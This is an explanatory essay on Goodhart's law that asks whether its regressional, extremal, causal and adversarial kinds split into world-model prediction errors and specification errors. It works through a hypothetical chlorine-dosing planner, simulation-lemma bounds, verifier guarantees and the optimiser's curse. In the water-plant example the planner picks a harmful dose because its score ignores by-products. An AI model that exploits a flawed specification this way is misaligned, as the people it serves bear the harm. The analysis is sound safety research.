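# Do the Four Kinds of Goodhart Failure Sort into Prediction Errors and Specification Errors?

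## What are the four kinds of Goodhart failure, and what are the two kinds of error?

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated it at a conference on monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply it to exam grades, hospital statistics, scientific citations and the training of AI systems. A standard scheme from AI safety research sorts these failures into four kinds, according to why the measure stops tracking the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

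Some AI systems choose their actions by predicting what each available plan would lead to, scoring the predicted outcomes against a written statement of what their designers want, and picking a plan with a high score. When a high-scoring plan turns out badly, the system may have mispredicted the outcome, which calls for a better model of the world, or predicted it correctly but misjudged it, which calls for a better statement of the goal. It would help designers if each of the four kinds of Goodhart failure pointed to one of these errors. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Goodhart's law has historically had two wordings, one about a failed prediction and the other about a bad objective.

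### One law in two wordings

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many set targets for the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country chose the measure, or aggregate, that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 might explain some of the decline, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

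At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and, by his own description, based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In a bibliography of its published research, the bank traces the first reference to the law to one of the two papers he gave there. He refers readers to a later reprint of that paper. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) is about the new approach to monetary control that the British authorities adopted in 1971, an experience he calls "troublesome and at times unhappy".

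Most people know a different sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which Goodhart credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is a study of the spread of audit through British universities. She drew on Keith Hoskin, who wrote in a 1996 chapter on accountability that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more universities expect them to get it.

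Goodhart's sentence concerns a regularity, a relation between two quantities such as money and income. People use such a relation to predict one quantity from the other, and when it collapses, their predictions go wrong. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model the law this way. They imagine a statistician who fits a formula to honestly reported data, for instance to score applicants for credit, and then makes the formula public. Later applicants can inflate the figures they report, at a cost. If a figure has weight β in the formula and inflating it by an amount a costs the applicant (c/2)a², the applicant gains β for every unit of inflation and stops where the next unit costs as much as it gains, at β/c. The prediction is then β²/c too high. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, applicants inflate by half a unit and the prediction is too high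 by one. Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess "Goodhart bias" and, in this simple case, remove it by lowering the formula's constant term by the same amount. There is nothing wrong with the statistician's aim of predicting accurately.

The popular sentence drops the second quantity. It mentions only a measure that somebody adopts as a target, so readers naturally conclude that the target was the wrong one. Machine-learning researchers often read the law this way. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi start from the popular wording and describe efforts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves an unknown intended goal from cases where it harms that goal.

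Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the popular version lost a good deal when "statistical regularity" became "measure", and that it is false as a general statement. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what it controls. A campaign against smallpox can likewise count infections and target them. Davies concludes that one should target the thing one cares about rather than an easier quantity that merely seems related to it. This is sound advice, but often one can't follow it. Even the thermostat responds only to the temperature at its sensor, so a lamp placed under the sensor will leave the rest of the room cold.

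The wordings differ partly in emphasis. Strathern's complaint that the degree class becomes less informative is also about prediction. The monetary episode can be described either as central banks mispredicting how much inflation would follow from a given growth of money, or as central banks targeting money growth when they wanted stable prices.

### The four kinds

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the four kinds at the end of 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expanded on them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, since nobody had laid those ideas out formally. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of their work, uses V for the true goal and U for the proxy, the quantity someone maximises instead. It illustrates each kind with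 an example from basketball.

Regressional Goodhart arises because choosing a high value of the proxy also selects for noise. The model is U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is the noise. An option with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X, so its V will tend to fall short of its U. For example, a scout might use height as a proxy for basketball ability because height helps in the game. But the best player, in MIRI's example, is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. This kind is mild in one respect, since options with a high U still have a higher V on average than options with a low U. Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless call it the most fundamental of the four and hold that nobody can avoid it, because every inexact measure contains some noise.

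In extremal Goodhart, the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at very high values of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus one error term up to some threshold, and as the goal plus a different error term above it. They also divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball at all. This couldn't be predicted from data on ordinary people. Very high values of the proxy are rare, and if one person in a million is that tall, his ability will barely affect the correlation between height and skill, whatever that ability is.

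Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, and the action breaks the proxy's relation to the goal. The example here swaps the roles of the two quantities, so that height is the goal V and basketball skill is the proxy U. Somebody who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Height contributes to skill, so the two are correlated in the population, but practice raises skill without changing height. In the terms of causal inference, the expected value of V rises with u when one *observes* U = u, but stays the same when one *sets* U = u. The problem does not arise for someone who only selects among existing cases, so a person looking for tall people among good basketball players would find them.

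Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent. Suppose this agent has a goal W that competes with V for the same resources, and knows that somebody is selecting on U. The agent then has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W instead of high values of V. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the kinds by what the regulator, their term for the person doing the optimising, does to the system. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when the regulator only selects among states of the system, for instance by accepting every state whose proxy value exceeds a fixed threshold. Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and adversarial failure requires somebody else with different aims.

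They add that the forms often occur together, as could easily have happened in the monetary episode. Each country chose the aggregate with the steadiest record. A steady record is partly luck, so the chosen aggregate would probably have done somewhat worse afterwards even without intervention, which is regressional Goodhart. Central banks then tried to control the quantity of money by means that may have had little effect on incomes, which would be causal Goodhart. Banks and borrowers also had an incentive to adapt to the controls. Goodhart puts most weight on this last mechanism, though he notes that the authorities face a temptation too, since a government that has announced a target would like to claim success.

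### A planner with two places to go wrong

The four kinds of Goodhart failure can occur in any system in which somebody optimises a measure, but the two errors belong to a narrower kind of system, such as the one proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). To give AI formal safety guarantees, the paper proposes surrounding an AI system with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does.

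They use the example of harm to explain why the first two components are needed. Suppose the designers want an AI system never to act in a way that harms a human. The specification must then include a formal definition of harm. The designers also need a world model to work out whether a given action in a given setting would lead to a human being harmed in that sense. Without a world model, a verifier can check how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what those outputs cause.

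The proof is therefore only as good as the world model and the specification it assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this for the world model and calculate the effect of its errors. If the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies the specification according to the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37 per cent, a weak guarantee. A better model raises this bound, but the bound applies only to the specification *as written*. If the specification leaves out some kind of harm, the guarantee does not cover that harm, even if ε is zero.

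The same paper ranks world models and specifications on two scales, by how much safety each would give if it worked. The top rank for world models is to have none, because the specification must hold in every possible world, so a wrong prediction could not cause a failure. The top rank for specifications is one that completely encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, so it could not misjudge anything. The designs people can build rank lower on both scales and can have both kinds of error.

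A safety specification in this sense is often a test that a plan passes or fails, whereas a planner usually needs a score to compare plans. The difference matters little here because one can treat a pass or fail as a score with two values. Dalrymple and colleagues also count bounded reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome, as a special case of specifications.

These parts let us define the two errors exactly. For each plan a, the world model assigns a probability P̂(o | a) to each possible outcome o, and the real probability is P(o | a). The specification assigns each outcome a score R̂(o), and the true goal, which is what the designers really want, assigns it a value R(o).

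- A *prediction error* is a difference between P̂ and P for some plan.
- A *specification error* is a difference between R̂ and R for some outcome.

A prediction error thus attaches to a plan, and a specification error attaches to an outcome no matter which plan leads there. The planner ranks plans by the score it expects:

U(a) = Σ P̂(o | a) R̂(o)

What the designers get, on average, is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) R(o)

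where both sums run over all outcomes. These are the proxy and the true goal of the taxonomy, written out for a planner. The difference U(a) − V(a) for the chosen plan is the *shortfall*, and since both errors can feed it, dividing it between them takes some care.

Some bad outcomes involve neither error. If the world model gives a plan a one per cent chance of disaster, and the real chance is one per cent, then a disaster is bad luck, not evidence against the model. A bug in the verifier might let through a plan that fails the test, but that is a calculation mistake that a sounder proof checker would catch. Errors about plans that the planner never chooses do no harm. They begin to matter as *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the planner searches for a high score, increases, because a planner that compares many plans is more likely to find one whose score is high by mistake.

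### Whether the two schemes line up

The taxonomy classifies failures by how a gap opens between proxy and goal, while the two kinds of error classify them by where in the planner the gap lies. Injuries can similarly be sorted by cause or by body part, and although some causes favour some parts, the cause doesn't determine the part. The four kinds of failure might relate to the two kinds of error in the same way, or they might sort cleanly, if each mechanism could act only on predictions or only on scores.

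The texts that set out the taxonomy leave open whether its four kinds sort into prediction errors and specification errors. Manheim and Garrabrant formally define the goal and the metric as functions of the same state of the system. If we take that state to be the outcome of a plan, every Goodhart failure is a specification error by definition, because the two functions assign different values to the same outcome and no prediction is involved. But they also compare a form of extremal Goodhart to what statisticians call "out of sample prediction", and in that case the metric looks much more like a forecast of the goal.

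The basketball examples have the same ambiguity. A scout who signs a clumsy seven-footer may have wanted ability, guessed at it from height, and guessed wrong. Or his club may have told him to sign the tallest player he could find, and he followed that bad instruction knowing how the man would play. The equation U = V + X describes both cases, and the taxonomy calls both regressional. Preventing a repeat would mean teaching the first scout to judge players and rewriting the second scout's instructions.

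### An invented water plant

Suppose a planner sets the dose of chlorine at a town's water plant. Chlorine kills germs, but it also reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products, some of which can damage health over years of drinking. The planner's world model takes a dose and the condition of the incoming water, and predicts how many customers will catch an infection from the water in a year and how concentrated the by-products will be. The specification subtracts one point for each infection and contains no other term. The true goal is water that is safe to drink, so illness counts against a dose whether germs or by-products cause it.

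Suppose first that the engineers fitted the world model to records from dry years, when the river ran clear. After a wet autumn the river carries far more organic matter, which uses up much of the chlorine before it reaches the germs. The model predicts three infections for the chosen dose, but sixty people fall ill. This is a prediction error, because the specification would have given sixty infections a very poor score, and the planner would have chosen a higher dose if the prediction had been correct. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe. In the same way, a perfect understanding of chlorine's chemistry would not have told the engineers how much organic matter the river carries after a wet autumn.

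Now suppose that the world model is accurate in every respect. It predicts that a very high dose would leave almost no infections but raise the concentration of by-products well above the safe level. The planner chooses that dose because the score doesn't penalize by-products. This is a specification error. More data about the river would not have helped, because the model had already predicted the unsafe concentration. A verifier could have certified either dose beforehand as the one with the best expected score.

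## How much of a bad outcome comes from each error?

In the two water plant cases above, the planner made one error at a time. Suppose it now makes both. The engineers fitted the world model to dry years, the specification counts only infections, and the autumn has been wet. The extra organic matter makes infections and by-products more likely than the model predicts.

To keep the arithmetic short, let the year end in one of three ways: the water is safe, it carries too many by-products, or it infects people. The designers value a safe year at 1 and a year of infections at 0. They put a year of by-products at −1, because people notice an outbreak and stop drinking the water, whereas nobody notices the by-products. The specification gives 1 to any year without infections. The planner picks a dose with these figures:

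| Outcome | Predicted probability | Real probability | Specification's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| By-products | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1 | −1 |
| Infected | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The planner predicts a score of 0.70 + 0.28 = 0.98. On average the designers get 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, so the shortfall is 0.88.

### Two ways to divide the shortfall

Write J(P, R) for the expected score of the plan when the outcomes have probabilities P and scores R. The shortfall is then J(P̂, R̂) − J(P, R), and one can divide it by correcting one thing at a time. Correcting the probabilities first gives

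J(P̂, R̂) − J(P, R) = [J(P̂, R̂) − J(P, R̂)] + [J(P, R̂) − J(P, R)]

With the real probabilities, the specification would score the plan at 0.90. The prediction error therefore accounts for 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 and the specification error for the remaining 0.80.

Correcting the scores first gives

J(P̂, R̂) − J(P, R) = [J(P̂, R̂) − J(P̂, R)] + [J(P̂, R) − J(P, R)]

With the true values and the model's own probabilities, the plan would be worth 0.70 − 0.28 = 0.42. In this order, the specification error accounts for 0.56 of the shortfall and the prediction error for 0.32. The prediction error's share of the shortfall is therefore 9 per cent or 36 per cent, depending on the order.

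The answers differ because the loss from a wrong prediction depends on the scores used to measure it. The model predicted safe water in some by-product years. Both outcomes have the same score under the specification, so that error adds no loss and only the missed infections count. Under the true values, predicting safe water in a by-product year is the worst error the model could make.

A little algebra isolates the disagreement. For a single outcome, write p̂ and p for the predicted and real probability, and r̂ and r for the score and the true value. Then

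p̂r̂ − pr = (p̂ − p)r + p(r̂ − r) + (p̂ − p)(r̂ − r)

Summed over the outcomes, the first part is the prediction error measured in true values (0.32), and the second is the specification error measured in real probabilities (0.80). The last part is the *interaction term*, which is nonzero only for outcomes with both errors. In the water plant, only by-products have both, and their interaction term is (0.28 − 0.40) × (1 − (−1)) = −0.24. The three parts add up to 0.88. If the probabilities are corrected first, the interaction term counts toward the prediction error, which falls from 0.32 to 0.08. If the scores are corrected first, it counts toward the specification error, which falls from 0.80 to 0.56.

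The term is negative here because the model underestimated by-products, which the specification overrated. The overrating therefore raised the planner's expectations less than it would have with an accurate model. If the model had overestimated by-products, the term would have been positive and the errors would have reinforced each other.

Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates between countries. A country's death rate is the sum, over age groups, of each group's share of the population times its death rate, so two countries can differ in their shares, their rates or both. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes how the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa divided such differences in 1955. One of her methods keeps the interaction as a third component. Another has only two components, and weights each difference in shares by the average of the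 two rates and each difference in rates by the average of the two shares. With probabilities in place of shares and scores in place of rates, this second method gives 0.20 for prediction and 0.68 for specification, each midway between the results from the two orders.

Averaging gives a single answer by assigning half the interaction term to each error, but that split is a convention that no fact about the water plant supports. The specification's score for by-products and their true value average to zero, so the 0.20 attributed to the prediction error leaves out by-products, even though the model underestimated them by twelve percentage points. The averaged figures also don't match the effect of any repair. An accurate model alone would cut the shortfall by 0.08, and a correct specification alone would cut it by 0.56.

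Cutting the shortfall doesn't necessarily improve the water, either. Suppose the planner could also choose a lower dose, and the model correctly predicts its outcomes as 0.45 safe, 0.15 by-products and 0.40 infected. The specification scores this dose at 0.60. Its true value is 0.30, which is better than the 0.10 that the designers now get. The planner chooses the higher dose with both errors in place (scoring it 0.98, against 0.60 for the lower dose), with only the model repaired (0.90 against 0.60), and with only the specification repaired (0.42 against 0.30). It switches to the lower dose only when both are repaired (0.10 against 0.30). Engineers who tried one repair, saw no improvement and undid it would be removing a repair they needed.

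### Outcomes that never happen

Correcting the scores first is also harder, because calculating J(P̂, R) requires a true value for everything the model predicts, and a bad model can predict things that never happen. Calculating J(P, R̂) doesn't require true values, because the engineers can carry out the plan and score the real results against the specification.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in a simple video game called Shooter, in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts one point, a bullseye adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. The shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. In one experiment, the planner's world model predicted each pixel from a patch of the previous frame. The patch was too small to predict the explosions correctly, so the model produced garbled images that never appear in the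 real game.

Talvitie first gave the planner a perfect reward function, which awarded points whenever a real explosion appeared on the screen. The world model's garbled images contained none, so hitting a target seemed to earn nothing, and the planner failed badly. Talvitie then trained another reward function on the garbled images, pairing each with the points that the real game awarded at the same moment. When the world model was also trained on its own predictions, this reward function let the planner do about as well as one with a perfect model.

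Garbled images have no true value, so the points that the trained function gave them weren't exactly specification errors. Yet replacing this function with the perfect one would have broken a working planner. Talvitie calls learning dynamics and learning rewards "inherently entangled" whenever the model cannot be perfect.

The same paper compares two ways of bounding a planner's error. The usual bound corrects the probabilities first, adding the errors in reward on real states to the errors in prediction. It assumes that a wrongly predicted state does as much harm as any state could. Talvitie's alternative runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions and compares only the rewards at each step. It has no separate term for prediction, so a wrong image with the right reward doesn't increase the bound. Talvitie proves that this bound is at least as close to the planner's actual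 error as a standard version of the usual one, though only for environments without chance and for test runs whose actions don't depend on what is on the screen.

### Errors over many steps

The planner at the water plant makes one choice, but most planners choose many actions in a row, and an error at one step can affect all the later ones. The basic result about such errors comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards which action to take in each state. Kearns and Singh (2002) called it the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It compares the total reward that a fixed policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) earns in the real environment with the total it earns in a model.

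Kearns and Singh prove that a model's total reward over T steps is right to within ε if the model gets every reward, and every probability of moving from one state to another, right to within α, where α is no larger than about (ε/NTG)². Here N is the number of states and G is the largest possible total. Because of the square, halving ε means cutting α to about a quarter. In their proof, errors in reward add up along a path through the states, whereas errors in the transition probabilities multiply, because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

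Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the constants. For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the usual form of the lemma limits the error in the total to

ε_R · H + ε_T · H(H − 1)/4

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward, and ε_T/2 is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. A wrong reward adds at most ε_R of error at each of the H steps. A wrong transition can add more because it leaves the model in the wrong state for the rest of the task. At each step, the model misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability. This adds at most ε_T/2 of error at every remaining step, because being in the wrong state changes a step's reward by at most one point. Summed over all H steps, the number of remaining steps is H(H − 1)/2.

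With ε_R and ε_T both at 0.01, the limits are as follows. The last column holds an improved bound that Lobel and Parr derive.

| Steps | From reward errors | From transition errors | Usual bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,498 | 2,508 | 803 |

A task of 1,000 steps offers at most 1,000 points, so a bound of 2,508 is useless. The bound is that high because the usual proof keeps adding misplaced probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and real distributions over states. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. They also construct a two-state example in which the error equals their bound for discounted rewards (where later rewards count for less),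 so nobody can lower that bound without further assumptions.

These bounds concern the shortfall of one policy. An error about a rejected policy can also harm the designers, if that policy was better than the chosen one and the planner underrated it. Lobel and Parr show that the loss relative to the best available policy is at most the error on the chosen policy plus the error on the best one.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that reward error is not severe compared with model error. That is fair when both errors are small, but specification errors are often large. If we rescale the water plant's true values to run from 0 to 1, by-products are worth 0, but the specification gives them 1. ε_R is then 1, and the improved bound allows an error as large as the whole range of possible totals, even if the model is perfect. The lemma is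 therefore a reason to worry more about transitions than about slightly inaccurate scores, but not more than about a specification that leaves out something that matters.

Data can also make reward errors look easier to reduce than they are. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a world model and a reward model on growing numbers of examples from an artificial environment. The reward model's error fell roughly in proportion to the number of examples, while doubling the data reduced the world model's error by only about 7 per cent. But every reward example was labelled with the true reward. Timor and colleagues also prove that if the rewards a system learns from have a systematic bias, averaging over more runs will not remove it.

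Timor and colleagues asked how much of the gap between expected and real reward comes from each model, which is close to this section's question. Their answer is again an upper bound with one term for each error. The bound held in all 525 cases they tested, but in the median case it was 29 times the real gap on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. Because the bound is so loose, the relative size of its two terms is weak evidence of which error caused the bad outcome in a particular case. Bounds of this kind also add up absolute values, so they can't show one error offsetting part of the other, as happened at the water plant.

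### What a verified plan guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for a verified plan of n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, has the same form as Lobel and Parr's overlap, with ε, the model's chance of error per step, in place of ε_T/2. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the bound is only 37 per cent over 1,000 steps. The bound would reach 99 per cent over the same 1,000 steps only if ε were about 1 in 100,000.

Lobel and Parr's version requires the error limit to hold in every state and under every policy. With a weaker reading of ε, the formula can fail. For example, a model might be wrong exactly once in every run of 1,000 steps, at a random step. Its chance of error at each step is then 0.001, as in the earlier example, but no run is free of error, so the guarantee fails. The formula holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that none has occurred so far*. If errors cluster, the real chance of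 an error-free run can also be far higher than the formula suggests. A model that is wrong throughout one run in a thousand and right throughout the others has a 99.9 per cent chance of an error-free run.

The limit must also hold for the plan that the search selects. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans, and its model is always wrong about ten of them and always right about the rest. Averaged over the plans, ε is 0.001. But if the model's mistakes make those ten look best, the planner will choose one of them, and for that plan ε is 1. Decision analysts call this general tendency the optimiser's curse. Some versions of the simulation lemma replace the worst case with an average over specific states. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), these are the states that the policy in question visits, and in *Reward-Free Curricula for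 Training Robust World Models* (2023), they are the states that the policy reaches inside the model. Testing a model on ordinary data measures its average error under whatever policy produced the data, which may be far from its error on the plan that a hard search selects.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want the world model to represent its own uncertainty and, where feasible, to allow for more possible effects than will actually occur. A plan must then pass under all of them. This makes the model less likely to be wrong about the selected plan, though fewer plans will pass.

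Even a sound value of ε covers only the specification as written. One can extend the bound by writing δ for the probability that the selected plan meets the specification and still violates the true goal:

probability of meeting the true goal ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ − δ

We can treat the water plant's specification as a test that a year passes if it has no infections. The chosen dose's actual probability of passing is 0.90. Years that pass but have too many by-products account for 0.40, which leaves 0.50 for safe water. Better modelling can raise the probability of passing to as much as 1, but it does not limit δ. Like ε, δ must hold for the plan that the search selects, and a search among plans that pass may well favour those that pass for bad reasons.

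### A system that does not pursue its specification

So far the planner has always chosen the highest-scoring plan it could find, but many AI systems don't search through plans in this way. In *training in imagination*, which Timor and colleagues study, engineers train a policy on sequences of events that a learned world model generates and a learned reward model scores. The trained policy is a neural network, and it may not choose the actions that would score highest.

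Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training practically never yields a system that satisfies its stated objective. They call the belief that it does the "objective satisfaction assumption", and give three reasons why it fails. *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible behaviour. *Estimation error* arises because the network learns from a finite set of examples, and what works best on those may not work best in use. *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best settings even for those examples. Together, the three errors make up the gap between how well the network satisfies its objective and how well anything could. All three remain even if the objective is perfect. They treat misspecification, the difference between the objective and what the developer wants, as a separate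 problem.

They also write that none of the three errors can be negative, which is true of approximation and estimation error but not of optimisation error. Engineers often stop training early because a network that fits its examples less closely can do better on new cases. When it does, the optimisation error is negative, so here too one error can offset part of another.

For a planner, the new gap fits in front of the old ones. Let a be the plan with the highest expected score, and b the plan that the trained system carries out instead. Then

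U(a) − V(b) = [U(a) − U(b)] + [U(b) − V(b)]

The first bracket is the expected score that the system gives up by not choosing *a*. The second is the shortfall of the plan it carried out, which we can divide as before.

Suppose the engineers replace the water plant's planner with a neural network, trained with an accurate world model and a specification that includes by-products. In all the training examples, brown water was full of organic matter, so the network learned to raise the chlorine dose whenever the river turned brown. One spring the river is brown with clay, which uses up little chlorine, and the network adds far too much. The world model would have predicted the harm, and the specification would have scored it poorly. Correcting either further would not help, because the fault is in what the network learned from them.

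One could still call this a specification error. Maier and colleagues describe estimation error as a possible "second source of misspecification", since a finite set of examples defines the objective only for the cases it covers, and none of the examples covered clay. The same three errors also arise in learned world models and learned reward models, which are trained networks too. They cause prediction errors in the world model and specification errors in the reward model.

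The guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' design does not depend on closing the additional gap, because the verifier checks the system's output regardless of how the system produced it. A network that has learned the wrong lesson about brown water may propose a bad dose, but the verifier would reject it if the model were accurate and the specification complete. A bad dose could still pass if the model mispredicts its effects or the specification wrongly allows them. Apart from bad luck and faults in the verifier, only a prediction error or a specification error can make a verified plan go wrong.

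## Is regressional Goodhart a fault of the prediction or of the objective?

Regressional Goodhart comes from the noise X in the equation U = V + X, where U is a plan's proxy value and V its true value. For the plan that a planner chooses, X is the amount by which the true value falls short of the proxy, so it can come from the world model, the specification or both. We can use the equation to calculate how far the best-looking plan will fall short, but not to determine which of them is at fault.

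### How much the best score overstates

Measure V and X from their averages, so that both average zero, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. We want the expected true value of a plan whose proxy we know. To find it, look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U:

Cov(V − kU, U) = Var(V) − k[Var(V) + Var(X)] = 0

k = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent. The average of V − kU is therefore still zero once we know U, so the expected true value is kU. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls each score toward the average.

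Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, and V and X each have a variance of 1. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top proxy score is about 3.5. Since k is one half, that plan's true value is about 1.8. By comparison, the best of the 100 plans is worth 2.5 on average, and a plan picked at random is worth zero. With 10,000 plans, the top proxy score rises to about 5.4 and the plan's true value to 2.7, so a harder search gives the designers a better plan, but one that falls further short of its proxy score.

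### Noise in the forecasts

If the specification is correct and all the noise comes from the world model, the planner faces what decision analysts call the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their result requires only that each option's estimate be unbiased, meaning right on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option and at most as high a true value, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero because nobody picked that option for its estimate.

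If three options have the same true value and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options it is 1.54. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If three true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), because the original paper printed 0.22 after a faulty simulation.

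Errors that all the options share do less damage. If the water plant's model underestimates the organic matter in the river, it may be too optimistic about every dose by a similar amount, so the error gives no dose an advantage. The forecasts are still wrong, but searching for the best dose hasn't made them worse.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker starts with a probability distribution for the true values, combines it with the estimates, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. The shrinkage formula is the simplest case. If the starting distribution and the description of the noise are both correct, the expected disappointment is zero.

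Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is to estimate them from the options themselves. If the proxy values of 100 plans have a variance of 2, and repeated measurements show that the noise has a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Smith and Winkler took a similar approach, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a paper that the statistician Andrew Gelman co-wrote a year later. Gelman describes the overlap in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) and says the two teams worked independently.

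There is good evidence that such corrections work in practice. Companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the winner tend to overestimate how well it will do. Mudd et al. (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tried their correction in simulations and on real data at Meta, where it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. It held up even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But it corrects only the estimate of the metric that the experiment measured, and doesn't show whether that metric was worth raising.

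### Noise in the specification

Now suppose that the water plant's world model is perfect, but the specification gives points for clear water as well as safe water, and clarity is unrelated to safety among the available plans. The plan with the highest score will probably get some of its points from clarity. The shrinkage formula applies exactly as before, with the points for clarity as the noise, even though the planner has correctly predicted what will happen.

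One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether unlimited data about the plans' outcomes would remove the noise. Smith and Winkler in effect build this test into their definition of an option's "true value", which is the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. Such an analysis would remove every forecasting error at the water plant, but not the points for clarity.

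The test has to allow for new *kinds* of data. A scout who wants good players and guesses at their ability from height will learn little by measuring height more precisely, but much more by watching them play, so the noise in his guesses is a prediction error. If his club had told him to sign the tallest man, the same noise would be a specification error, because watching the players would not change whom he signs.

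A specification that leaves out something valuable behaves differently from one that rewards something irrelevant. Suppose the true goal is A + B, where A and B are independent and each has a variance of 1, but the specification counts only A. The best of 100 plans by this specification scores about 2.5. Its true value is also about 2.5, so there is no disappointment on average, because selecting for a high A does not change the expected value of B. But the best plan for A + B would have been worth about 3.5, and better forecasts do not recover the difference.

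The two cases differ because points for clarity are independent of the *goal*, as the model requires of noise, whereas B is independent of the *proxy*. Manheim and Garrabrant treat both as an ignored additional cause, and write that either can make regressional Goodhart worse. Only points for clarity produce a predictable disappointment. Omitting a feature does lead to disappointment when that feature gets worse as the score improves, as by-products do when the chlorine dose goes up, but then the feature is no longer independent of the proxy.

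In principle, shrinkage would also correct the planner's expectations about clarity if the planner had the variance of the irrelevant points. The plant can detect forecasting noise by comparing its forecasts with its results. But this comparison won't reveal the irrelevant points if the plant scores the results with the same specification, because a plan expected to earn 3.5 will then earn 3.5. To estimate their variance, somebody has to judge the results by another standard.

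### Goodhart's Curse

A planner can have both kinds of noise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the optimiser's curse combined with Goodhart's law. He argues that a powerful search for high U will find plans for which U exceeds V, even if U is an unbiased estimate of V for any one plan. This happens without anyone intending it, because a plan with an upward error is more likely to have a high score.

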